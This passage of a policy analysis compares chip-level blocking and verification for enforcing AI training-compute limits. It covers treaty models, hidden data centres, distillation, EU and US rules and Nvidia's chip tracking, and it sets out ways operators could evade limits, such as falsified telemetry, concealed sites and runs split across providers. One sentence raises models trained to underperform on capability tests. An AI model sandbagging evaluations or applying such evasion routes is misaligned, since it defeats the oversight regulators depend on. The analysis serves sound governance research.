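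Under verification, a shared flaw produces false receipts with valid signatures. The regulator would believe that the operator had complied until it discovered the flaw, and would then have to question every receipt the faulty version had signed. It could still check those receipts against other evidence, such as electricity records or re-runs of stored training segments. A regulator that relied on blocking alone might not have kept such records.

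Verification can also avoid depending on one type of device. The data-centre gateway described earlier, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), needs no processor that both sides trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a similar design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It works with existing AI hardware and doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone to protect against tampering, but it needs guards and inspectors to make sure all the equipment is installed and wired correctly.

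Duplicate hardware can reduce the risk that a state will get around blocking by exploiting a design flaw. *International Security Applications* suggests that two rival groups of states could each design a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If a state had a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each design, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 1% chance of finding one in both. But an error in the shared specification would affect both processors, and a fault in either one would halt the chip.

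Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority, so that one faulty processor couldn't halt lawful work. The extra hardware would add to the cost. *International Security Applications* gives the example of duplicate components raising overhead from 5% to 10%.

Testing finished chips would catch some tampering at the factory. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand in detail, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance would exceed 99.99%. Inspectors would still have to recognise the weakness, which is hardest if it is part of the approved design, because the chip would then match that design exactly.

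### Smuggled, older and hidden chips

Blocking has a clear advantage when someone steals or smuggles a chip. A chip with a built-in ruleset applies the limit wherever it is, even if the regulator doesn't know it is missing. A chip that needs licences stops when its last one runs out, provided the regulator knows not to renew it. Verification has no effect on a smuggled chip until someone finds it. Missing receipts show something is wrong, but not where the chip has gone or what it is doing.

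A state could evade the limits by falsely reporting chips as lost. If it had a million H100s and claimed to have lost 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. *International Security Applications* calls this the "missing chips problem" and proposes refusing licences to chips reported lost. A state that really had lost them would have no reason to object.

Neither approach covers chips made without the mechanism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, predicts that such chips will remain in use for years with few or no guarantees. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes using manufacturers' records to take a census of these chips, then retrofitting some of them. It predicts that the census would find the great majority, since a fairly small number of companies own them. But governments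 could pressure companies to falsify records, and proving that no secret government data centre existed would be very hard.

The same study's proposal would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, although the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. According to the study, no one could easily buy enough of them to train a leading model without being noticed. States that can manufacture chips could also go back to making them without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues expect that any such change would be gradual, which would give other states time to react.

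Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the compute limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are undeclared. They conclude that the search for undeclared chips fails first, because smaller sites can exceed a lower limit. Most of the treaty proposals they reviewed concentrate on chips that are already under control.

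Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and located the sites that hold 15% of them, or about 3 million, although it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of those, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

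The table gives their description of each size of site and how long such a site would take to reach each of two possible limits if each chip ran at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| H100s at the site | What an observer might notice | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | A power draw of about 10 megawatts and unusually large water-cooling equipment | 29 days | 3 days |
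| 1,000 | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 9.5 months |

The earlier estimate that satellites can find sites with at least 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

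A site with 1,000 H100s is small enough to escape notice, yet it could break a limit of 10^25 FLOP in less than a year. It could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest among the treaties compared, in a month. Electricity records wouldn't narrow the search much, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s.

### Dangerous models below the limit

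Even if every chip obeyed the limit, a model trained with less compute could be as dangerous as those the limit was meant to prevent. Better training methods make this more likely every year. If the compute needed for a given capability halved annually (an illustrative rate), a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. To keep preventing such models, the regulator would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level, which a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed in 36 days.

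Developers can also build on existing models. Distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities for much less compute. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model for sale. A strict ceiling would prohibit training the large model, but a suitable model's parameters might already have been made public before the treaty, and nobody can recall them. Fine-tuning such a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it.

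A developer could also combine several smaller models. Five models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none of them exceeds a limit of 10^25. If they divide up a task and check one another's work, the system may be more capable than any single model in it. Ansari notes that it is unclear what counts as a distinct model in such cases. A developer can also improve results by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer, without adding to its training compute.

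Lowering the limit to catch all this would affect many harmless users. Ansari cites a warning that a threshold low enough to stop attacks using small models would seriously disrupt academic and business work. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the EU's duties focused on the largest developers. But a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its limit as training becomes more efficient.

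*International Security Applications* answers the efficiency objection by arguing that better methods also help the developers with the most compute, so those developers should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against threats from weaker ones. It would then be enough to regulate the leading models, even as they improve. This is a good argument for requiring the largest developers to test their models, but a weaker one for a fixed ceiling, because the ceiling also holds back the defenders while everyone else catches up.

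Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to supplement compute limits with tests of what models can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require such tests during training and refuse to continue if a model scored too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

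## Who must be trusted under each approach, and can the two be combined?

Under automatic blocking, users must trust whoever sets the chips' rules, and every party must trust that nobody else can break the chips. Under verification, operators must trust inspectors or software with some information about their work, and states must trust one another to act on a violation. Regulators can combine the two approaches. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include both a way to check what chips have done and either a kill switch or expiring licences.

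### Rules enforced wholly on the device

Dalrymple's original FlexHEG idea, in which chips applied an agreed ruleset and reported to no one, required very little trust in people. The 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, argued that even human inspections would be unnecessary. It favored blocking because punishment may come too late, as no penalty would matter after an AI catastrophe. It therefore held that states needed to know their rivals had no technical means of breaking the rules.

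The idea also included protection from the rule-makers. Petrie and colleagues considered it critical that the ruleset would restrict future rulesets, so that, for example, no later update could make the chips report to the authorities. Without that restriction, governments could promise privacy at the start and withdraw it in the next update.

By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that early versions probably couldn't work this way. One reason is that a chip can't detect intent. Searching a program for weaknesses is the same computation whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it. Another is that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them while a developer tries to fool the test. The authorities would therefore need some information about users, which would end the complete privacy that Dalrymple wanted.

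They also thought nobody could justify relying on the hardware and software alone until the technology had been widely used. Inspectors would have to look for tampering, which would require a register of each chip's owner and location.

Restricting future rules would be just as difficult. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, then build the check into a layer of firmware that nobody could update, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Governments might also decline to limit their own power to change the rules.

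A plain compute limit avoids the problems of intent and safety, because the chip only has to count. Petrie and colleagues call it one of the most basic rules a guarantee processor could enforce, and the 2024 memo lists it first among the uses. The other objections still apply, because even a chip that counts perfectly needs a casing that a hostile state can't open, and the chip's owner still has to worry about what the next update will contain.

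### What each approach reveals

Blocking could in principle reveal nothing about an operator's work, while verification always reveals something, though possibly only a yes or no. An operator's chips could sign a statement that they had followed a certain ruleset up to a certain date, without revealing anything else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that even a military data centre could work this way, with no connection to outside networks and only these short statements leaving the building.

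Unlike a target of secret surveillance, the operator would always know what it was disclosing and could refuse a demand it considered illegal. However, a refusal could bring the same penalties as a violation.

A yes-or-no answer is enough only if software can work it out. Otherwise, someone has to read the detailed records. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector do this in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually replace the inspector and give a stronger guarantee of secrecy, but both sides would have to trust the agent. Enforcing a compute limit should rarely require such inspections, except in disputes such as whether a file of "training data" contains a hidden model.

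In practice, blocking would lose much of its privacy advantage. According to Aarne and Petrie, chips could do without a registry only if they were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and faced no competition from unprotected chips. They consider this very unlikely when states first rely on the technology. A mature system might eventually leave most AI chips untracked.

Some kinds of blocking reveal far more than verification does. Scher and Thiergart describe workload approval, in which a chip runs only jobs that a verifier has signed, and warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. For example, before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give its technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the data.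 American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They couldn't take data out of the building, but they would learn much more than whether the run was below a threshold.

Privacy therefore depends heavily on whether software or a person makes the decision. A chip can keep a developer's methods secret whether it blocks by counting or signs a yes-or-no answer.

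### Power over other people's chips

Under verification, a government has to examine the evidence and then impose a fine or sanctions to restrict an operator. Blocking makes this possible with almost no effort, because a single signed update can restrict every chip that installs it.

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification gives governments little new power, since a determined state can already spy on its citizens. This is mostly convincing, but cheap and reliable proof could tempt governments to demand more of it. Aarne and Petrie accept that the technology would make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

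A common ruleset applies to everyone, whereas an authority that issues licences can single out one operator. But a neutrally worded rule can still target particular operators. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one country.

Their main protection against such abuse is to require signatures from all of a small group of major states. Each could then veto a rule aimed at it. Majority voting would protect them less, because the others could outvote one state and force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on a veto.

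A veto protects states from one another, but it doesn't protect a company or a citizen from a restriction that every government supports. Smaller states might have to share a single signature.

Vetoes also make it hard to tighten a compute limit, because the state most willing to take risks can refuse. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If one state blocked any change for two years, a model that once needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP could be trained within a limit of 10^25. The draft treaty partly solves this by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so every other country would have to trust them.

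The more signatures a licence requires, the easier it is to shut down an operator, because withholding any one of them stops the chip. If five states had to sign each licence, any of them could do this alone. If one signature out of five were enough, operators would be well protected, because all five states would have to refuse. But each state could then break the treaty and keep licensing its own data centres. No number of required signatures fully prevents both abuse and evasion.

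The other protection is the baseline ruleset described earlier, a guaranteed minimum of permitted uses that Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Besides any work on small clusters, it could include specific workloads that the authorities have permanently approved.

The protection this offers would depend on the size of the cluster. Suppose the baseline allowed 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At the rate used in earlier examples, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the exception would hardly weaken that limit. An operator with 10,000 chips could divide them into 625 such clusters, each with enough memory to run the 250-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. People could therefore keep using existing AI models even if every government withheld its signature, but a company that wanted to train a new large model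 would get almost no protection.

Permanent approvals are risky because, as Petrie and colleagues warn, people may discover a model's dangers long after the authorities have approved it. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rulesets to be very hard to build into early blocking chips, so these chips might well lack the main protection for ordinary users.

A simpler safeguard is to make updates optional. Owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, so in effect a compute limit could be raised but never lowered. This would suit a limit that started out very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and that governments planned to relax as they learned more.

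Manufacturers could also abuse their position. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Rivals could also make the protective casings for each other's chips, since each would want a casing that the other couldn't open. But they couldn't safely make each other's guarantee processors, because the maker might hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

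Finished devices would go to buyers at random, so a state that had sabotaged a batch couldn't arrange to receive it. Even so, everyone would depend heavily on one component, the guarantee processor. Ansari points out that it is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits but is also a single point of failure.

### Two kinds of treaty

Aarne and Petrie compare treaties based on verification with treaties based on a shared ruleset. Under a verification treaty, states equip many of their data-centre AI chips to produce evidence of compliance. A state can leave at any time by stopping its reports and using its chips as it likes. The other states would notice when its next report did not arrive, and could then drop the limits themselves.

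Under a ruleset treaty, the chips enforce the limit and no state can change the rules alone, so none can leave suddenly. A state could still leave gradually by making new chips without the mechanism.

A ruleset treaty therefore looks more stable, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification treaty would be more stable. Under a ruleset treaty, as mentioned earlier, one state might secretly free its own chips from the limit, and its rivals might need a long time to remove the restrictions on theirs, even after finding out. Under verification, the rivals' chips would never have been restricted, so they could respond at once.

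Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to compare the treaties. Staying in the treaty is worth 1 to each power, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If an uncontrolled race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the first power to break the treaty otherwise wins with probability p, then

value of breaking the treaty = W × (1 − c) × p

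The treaty is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest W = 1.5 and c = 10% as reasonable values, in which case the treaty holds as long as p is below 74%. Suppose a power that breaks a verification treaty has a 55% chance of winning, because its rival responds quickly. Breaking the treaty is then worth 0.74, and it does better to stay. If a secret flaw in a ruleset treaty gives it a 90% chance, breaking the treaty is worth 1.22. (The 55% and 90% are only illustrative.)

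The result depends strongly on how much states want to win:

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (c) | The treaty holds if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

With the values in the last row, a state would break the treaty even if moving first gave it no advantage. At the other extreme, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes breaking the treaty a bad choice however large the advantage. The formula puts that level at 1 − 1/W, or one third if W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/W, which is correct only if W is 2.)

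The model probably makes treaties look somewhat too stable. It rates defeat by a rival as badly as a catastrophe such as nuclear war, though Aarne and Petrie accept that most states would prefer defeat. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% would fall to 68%.

Persuading the leading power to join could also be harder than persuading it to stay. With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning outside the treaty would value the race at 1.08, so it wouldn't sign. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or its rival offered concessions. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model is more useful for identifying what matters, especially how fast the other side can respond, than for predicting whether a treaty would last.

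A ruleset treaty would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules very briefly. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that this would have to happen within perhaps hours, which they didn't find particularly plausible at the time. But exceeding a compute limit can take only hours. A state with a million H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. Having the model doesn't by itself give a state a decisive advantage, but monthly reports would be too slow for a state with that many chips.

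A verification treaty would also leave both sides with large, unrestricted clusters. If the treaty collapsed, both could immediately use those clusters for the training it had prohibited, and the race could become more dangerous than it was before the treaty.

### Ways to combine blocking and verification

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares a combined system to income tax. Employers withhold tax before workers receive their wages, and auditors later check for evasion. For AI, chips with compute caps or licences would stop most forbidden training, and auditors would look for operators who had got around them. Blocking without audits would encourage secret evasion.

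One combination requires no outside rule-maker. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments, in which an owner puts its own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and can't withdraw early. The chips can prove to others that the commitment is in force. For example, two states could each make six-month commitments to a limit of 10^25 FLOP and promise to renew them two months before they expire. If one didn't renew, the other would have two months' warning while both were still bound.

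Neither state would want to commit first, so they could take turns committing some of their chips. If each had 100,000 chips and committed 10,000 at a time, the gap between them would never exceed 10,000 chips.

Binding commitments reduce the problem of abuse, since each owner chooses its own limits. They still depend on tamper-resistant hardware, and an owner who found an error in the rules might have to wait for the commitment to expire. They also cover only the chips a state has enrolled. Aarne and Petrie note that an operator willing to break the rules openly could use other hardware.

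Another option is to renew a chip's licence only if its operator has accounted for how the chip was used in the previous period. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences for very large training runs that depend on passing an audit, and regular reports could serve the same purpose. With the weekly licences in the earlier example, an operator with 10,000 H100s and no spare licences could perform at most 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of a forbidden run, about a quarter of a 10^25 limit, before it was denied the next licence for lack of evidence. Under verification alone, the chips would keep running while the regulator investigated.

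This works only if the evidence is genuine. It also gives the licensing authority the power to refuse a renewal for political reasons, so operators would need a way to appeal. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities should be able to prove how they have used such powers. Anyone can easily confirm that a licence exists by checking its signature, but it is harder to prove that an authority has not issued one.

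Chips could also block only the clearest violations, with verification used for the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ruleset could prohibit training certain especially dangerous models, while developers of other powerful models would share verifiable test results. Chips would then not need to assess whether a model was safe.

The same approach could deal with counting errors. Suppose the legal limit is 10^25 FLOP and the chips' count may be up to 25% too high or too low. If the chips halt a run when their count reaches 1.25 × 10^25, they never stop a lawful run, and they stop an unlawful one at about 1.67 × 10^25 actual FLOP at the latest. Auditors would examine runs near the legal limit, and developers who had exceeded it would face penalties. This division of work seems sensible because counting errors would no longer halt lawful training, and the chips would stop large violations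 without an audit. The regulator would also need some evidence that didn't come from the guarantee processors, since a flaw in those could defeat the block and falsify the receipts.

The draft treaty combines the approaches without depending on new chips. Under Article VII, inspectors and sensors monitor how operators use their chips. Operators must switch off any chips whose use the treaty's technical body can't verify well enough, even if it hasn't found a violation.

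The reasoning behind the clause is that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. Until better technology exists, chips need to be either monitored continuously on site or powered off. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that suitable on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and that retrofitting chips could then take one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. The treaty would also allow mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

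The clause could shut down lawful services just because nobody had found a way to check them, so operators would have to trust the technical body to judge the evidence fairly. The commentary accepts that governments could misuse parts of the treaty for authoritarian ends, but argues that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave superintelligent AI under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That argument is persuasive only to readers who expect such AI fairly soon. It also doesn't explain why the treaty should give so much authority to two governments.

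The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could protect its own data centres from an order to switch off. The host state could also stop anyone from cutting a building's power, and both Council members would have to agree to any remote disablement. For the two most powerful parties, the clause is therefore closer to verification than to blocking. If one refused to switch off its chips, the other would know it could no longer rely on the treaty and would have to decide how to respond.

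## What do present laws and products do?

Present practice is much closer to verification than to blocking. Companies declare how much computation they used or where their chips are, and authorities can check some of those declarations and impose penalties. The newest tools can confirm a chip's identity and rough location, but they don't count the computation in a training run. One member of the US Congress plans to introduce a bill, no earlier than 2027, under which chips would need a licence to operate, which would be a form of automatic blocking.

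### What the EU can ask developers

The EU's AI Act is the existing law closest to the limits discussed so far, because its threshold applies to the total compute behind a model. Developers still calculate that total themselves, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act if it doubts their figures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

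The Commission's usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can demand documents and any other information needed to show that a developer has met its duties. It can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Annex XI of the Act requires the documents to state the training time and the computing resources used for training, for example in FLOP. This requirement also covers models below the threshold, although some open-source models are exempt. The Commission can therefore question a company that has never reported a large run. It could probably also ask for chip invoices and training logs to check the company's figure.

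If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A regulation on how these evaluations work has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft regulation also mentioned access to the model's parameters and the computers that host it.

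Even access to the parameters would give the evaluators only one of the two numbers they need to calculate training compute. They could learn that a model has 200 billion parameters, but not how much text the developer trained it on. Training on 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, while 9 trillion would take 1.08 × 10^25, just over it. The finished model is the same size in both cases, so the evaluators would still depend on the developer's training records.

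The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq lists their subjects as safety, security, monitoring, copyright and training data. Training compute is not on the list. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, so checks of reported compute may be rare in any case.

### A US limit on rented computing power

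A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits computing speed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, said it issued the rule to stop companies from getting around those controls by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains when the rule applies. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. (This kind of licence is a legal permission to export, and the chip doesn't check it.)

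The unit is roughly a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits used for each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the rate used in earlier examples, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would slow a large training run but not limit its total compute. It works much like the cluster size limits described earlier, except that it is enforced through paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't supply enough information, the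 exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

### Auditing what cloud companies supply

A proposal from September 2026 would measure total computation instead. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest "compute provisioning audits", which would work as follows:

1. A cloud company collects its records of the chips each customer used, along with bills and any readings of utilisation or power.
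2. For each customer, it multiplies the chips' maximum speed by their utilisation, the number of chips and the seconds they were active.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares them with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor.

A customer who used 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for six months would perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same customer also rented 1,000 from a second company and used them in the same way, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, but neither company would report more than 10^25. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A report would also be too low if the cloud company had to assume a standard utilisation figure and the customer's chips achieved a higher one.

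The audits would be a simple form of compute accounting, and Avellar and Grunewald think they could start within about a year. But a customer's total may include inference and several separate models, so a high figure would only be a reason to investigate. A large customer could also finish a forbidden run long before the next six-monthly report was due. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of the paper's methods depend partly on trusting the companies that supply the records.

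### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from buying advanced chips legally and then smuggling them to China. It concerns where chips are and does not address the size of training runs. A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That version would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to make exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them.

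The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists the permitted methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips
- signals between the chip and a trusted server at a known location
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves

The first two methods require no change to the chip. Rehman criticises the word "periodic" because owners who know when an inspection is due can move chips beforehand. Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly displayed dummy servers with copied serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China.

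The committee's version also provides for stronger mechanisms later. Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory until about the end of 2030.

The bill isn't law yet. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that House and Senate leaders approved adding it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

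### How signal delay bounds a chip's location

The third method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply to prove its identity, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

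If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. A chip in Beijing couldn't answer a landmark in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, in less than 30 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method can show that a chip isn't too far away, but doesn't reveal its exact position. Several landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

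A slow reply proves little, since the cause may be distance, a busy network or an owner who deliberately delays the signal. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a regulator might assume ordinary network speeds to get a tighter bound on the chip's distance. An owner with an unusually direct connection could then make a distant chip seem closer. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker could take over a landmark, and that the method can't locate chips in transit because it only works when they are switched on and connected.

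The method is cheap, with estimated costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does some of this. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool so that they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

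TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers. It has read-only access to the chips' telemetry, which it sends to an Nvidia cloud service. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool uses telemetry and communication delays to assess the chips' location. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement for overseas providers will start or exactly how it will establish location in an audit.

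Fleet Intelligence is therefore a verification tool, and reading telemetry doesn't let it stop a chip. Some of its data might help a regulator look for large training runs, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also used ordinary Nvidia telemetry. But an operator with full control of the host computer can falsify these readings, and attestation of a chip's identity doesn't show how much work the chip has done.

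### Foster's plan for chips that need a licence

Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting. The Chip Security Act might reveal that a chip was in the wrong country but wouldn't provide a way to disable it.

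Foster's plan would bring automatic blocking into US law, but it wouldn't by itself limit the size of a model. To do that, as with the operating licences described earlier, the authority would have to require evidence about training before renewing a licence, or the chips would have to count operations themselves. The licences would also have to expire while the chips were running, because a check made only when the chips connect wouldn't stop a training run already in progress.

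### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection now looks weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence and an earlier prototype that located H100s by signal delay are better evidence that tracking is feasible.

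Industry groups also warned in 2025 that tracking might cost too much and fail to achieve its goals. The published cost estimates are small for a company of Nvidia's size, but they cover only firmware and landmarks, not the work customers would have to do. Another concern is that foreign customers might distrust tracked chips and buy from competitors such as Huawei. Transformer pointed out that Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale, but they could catch up, so this objection is harder to dismiss than the one about cost.

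China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked whether location features could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. TRT World reports that security specialists think designers can add location checks without exposing customers' data or weakening the chip. Their view is a good answer to the fear of spying, because a delay check needs only a signed reply and a time measurement.

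It answers the fear of outside control less completely. Nvidia has argued that kill switches and secret backdoors create dangerous vulnerabilities. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the proposed law wouldn't require kill switches, but that some policy experts fear location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip. Foster's plan gives that fear some basis, and Nvidia's argument applies much more directly to his plan because refusing a licence would disable a chip.

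### How far this is from a limit in hardware

If the operator in the earlier example began its 87-day run in the EU today, it would have to notify the Commission but could continue training. If it used Fleet Intelligence, the tool could report 10,000 chips in the right place throughout the run, whether they trained one model or fifty.

To stop that run at 10^25 FLOP, the chips would need a count that the operator can't falsify, a record of data moving from chip to chip, and an interlock that can halt the run. None of the laws or products described here provides any of these. Attestation and location checks would be more useful for compute accounting, since a regulator has to know which chips an operator has before it can ask what all of them did.
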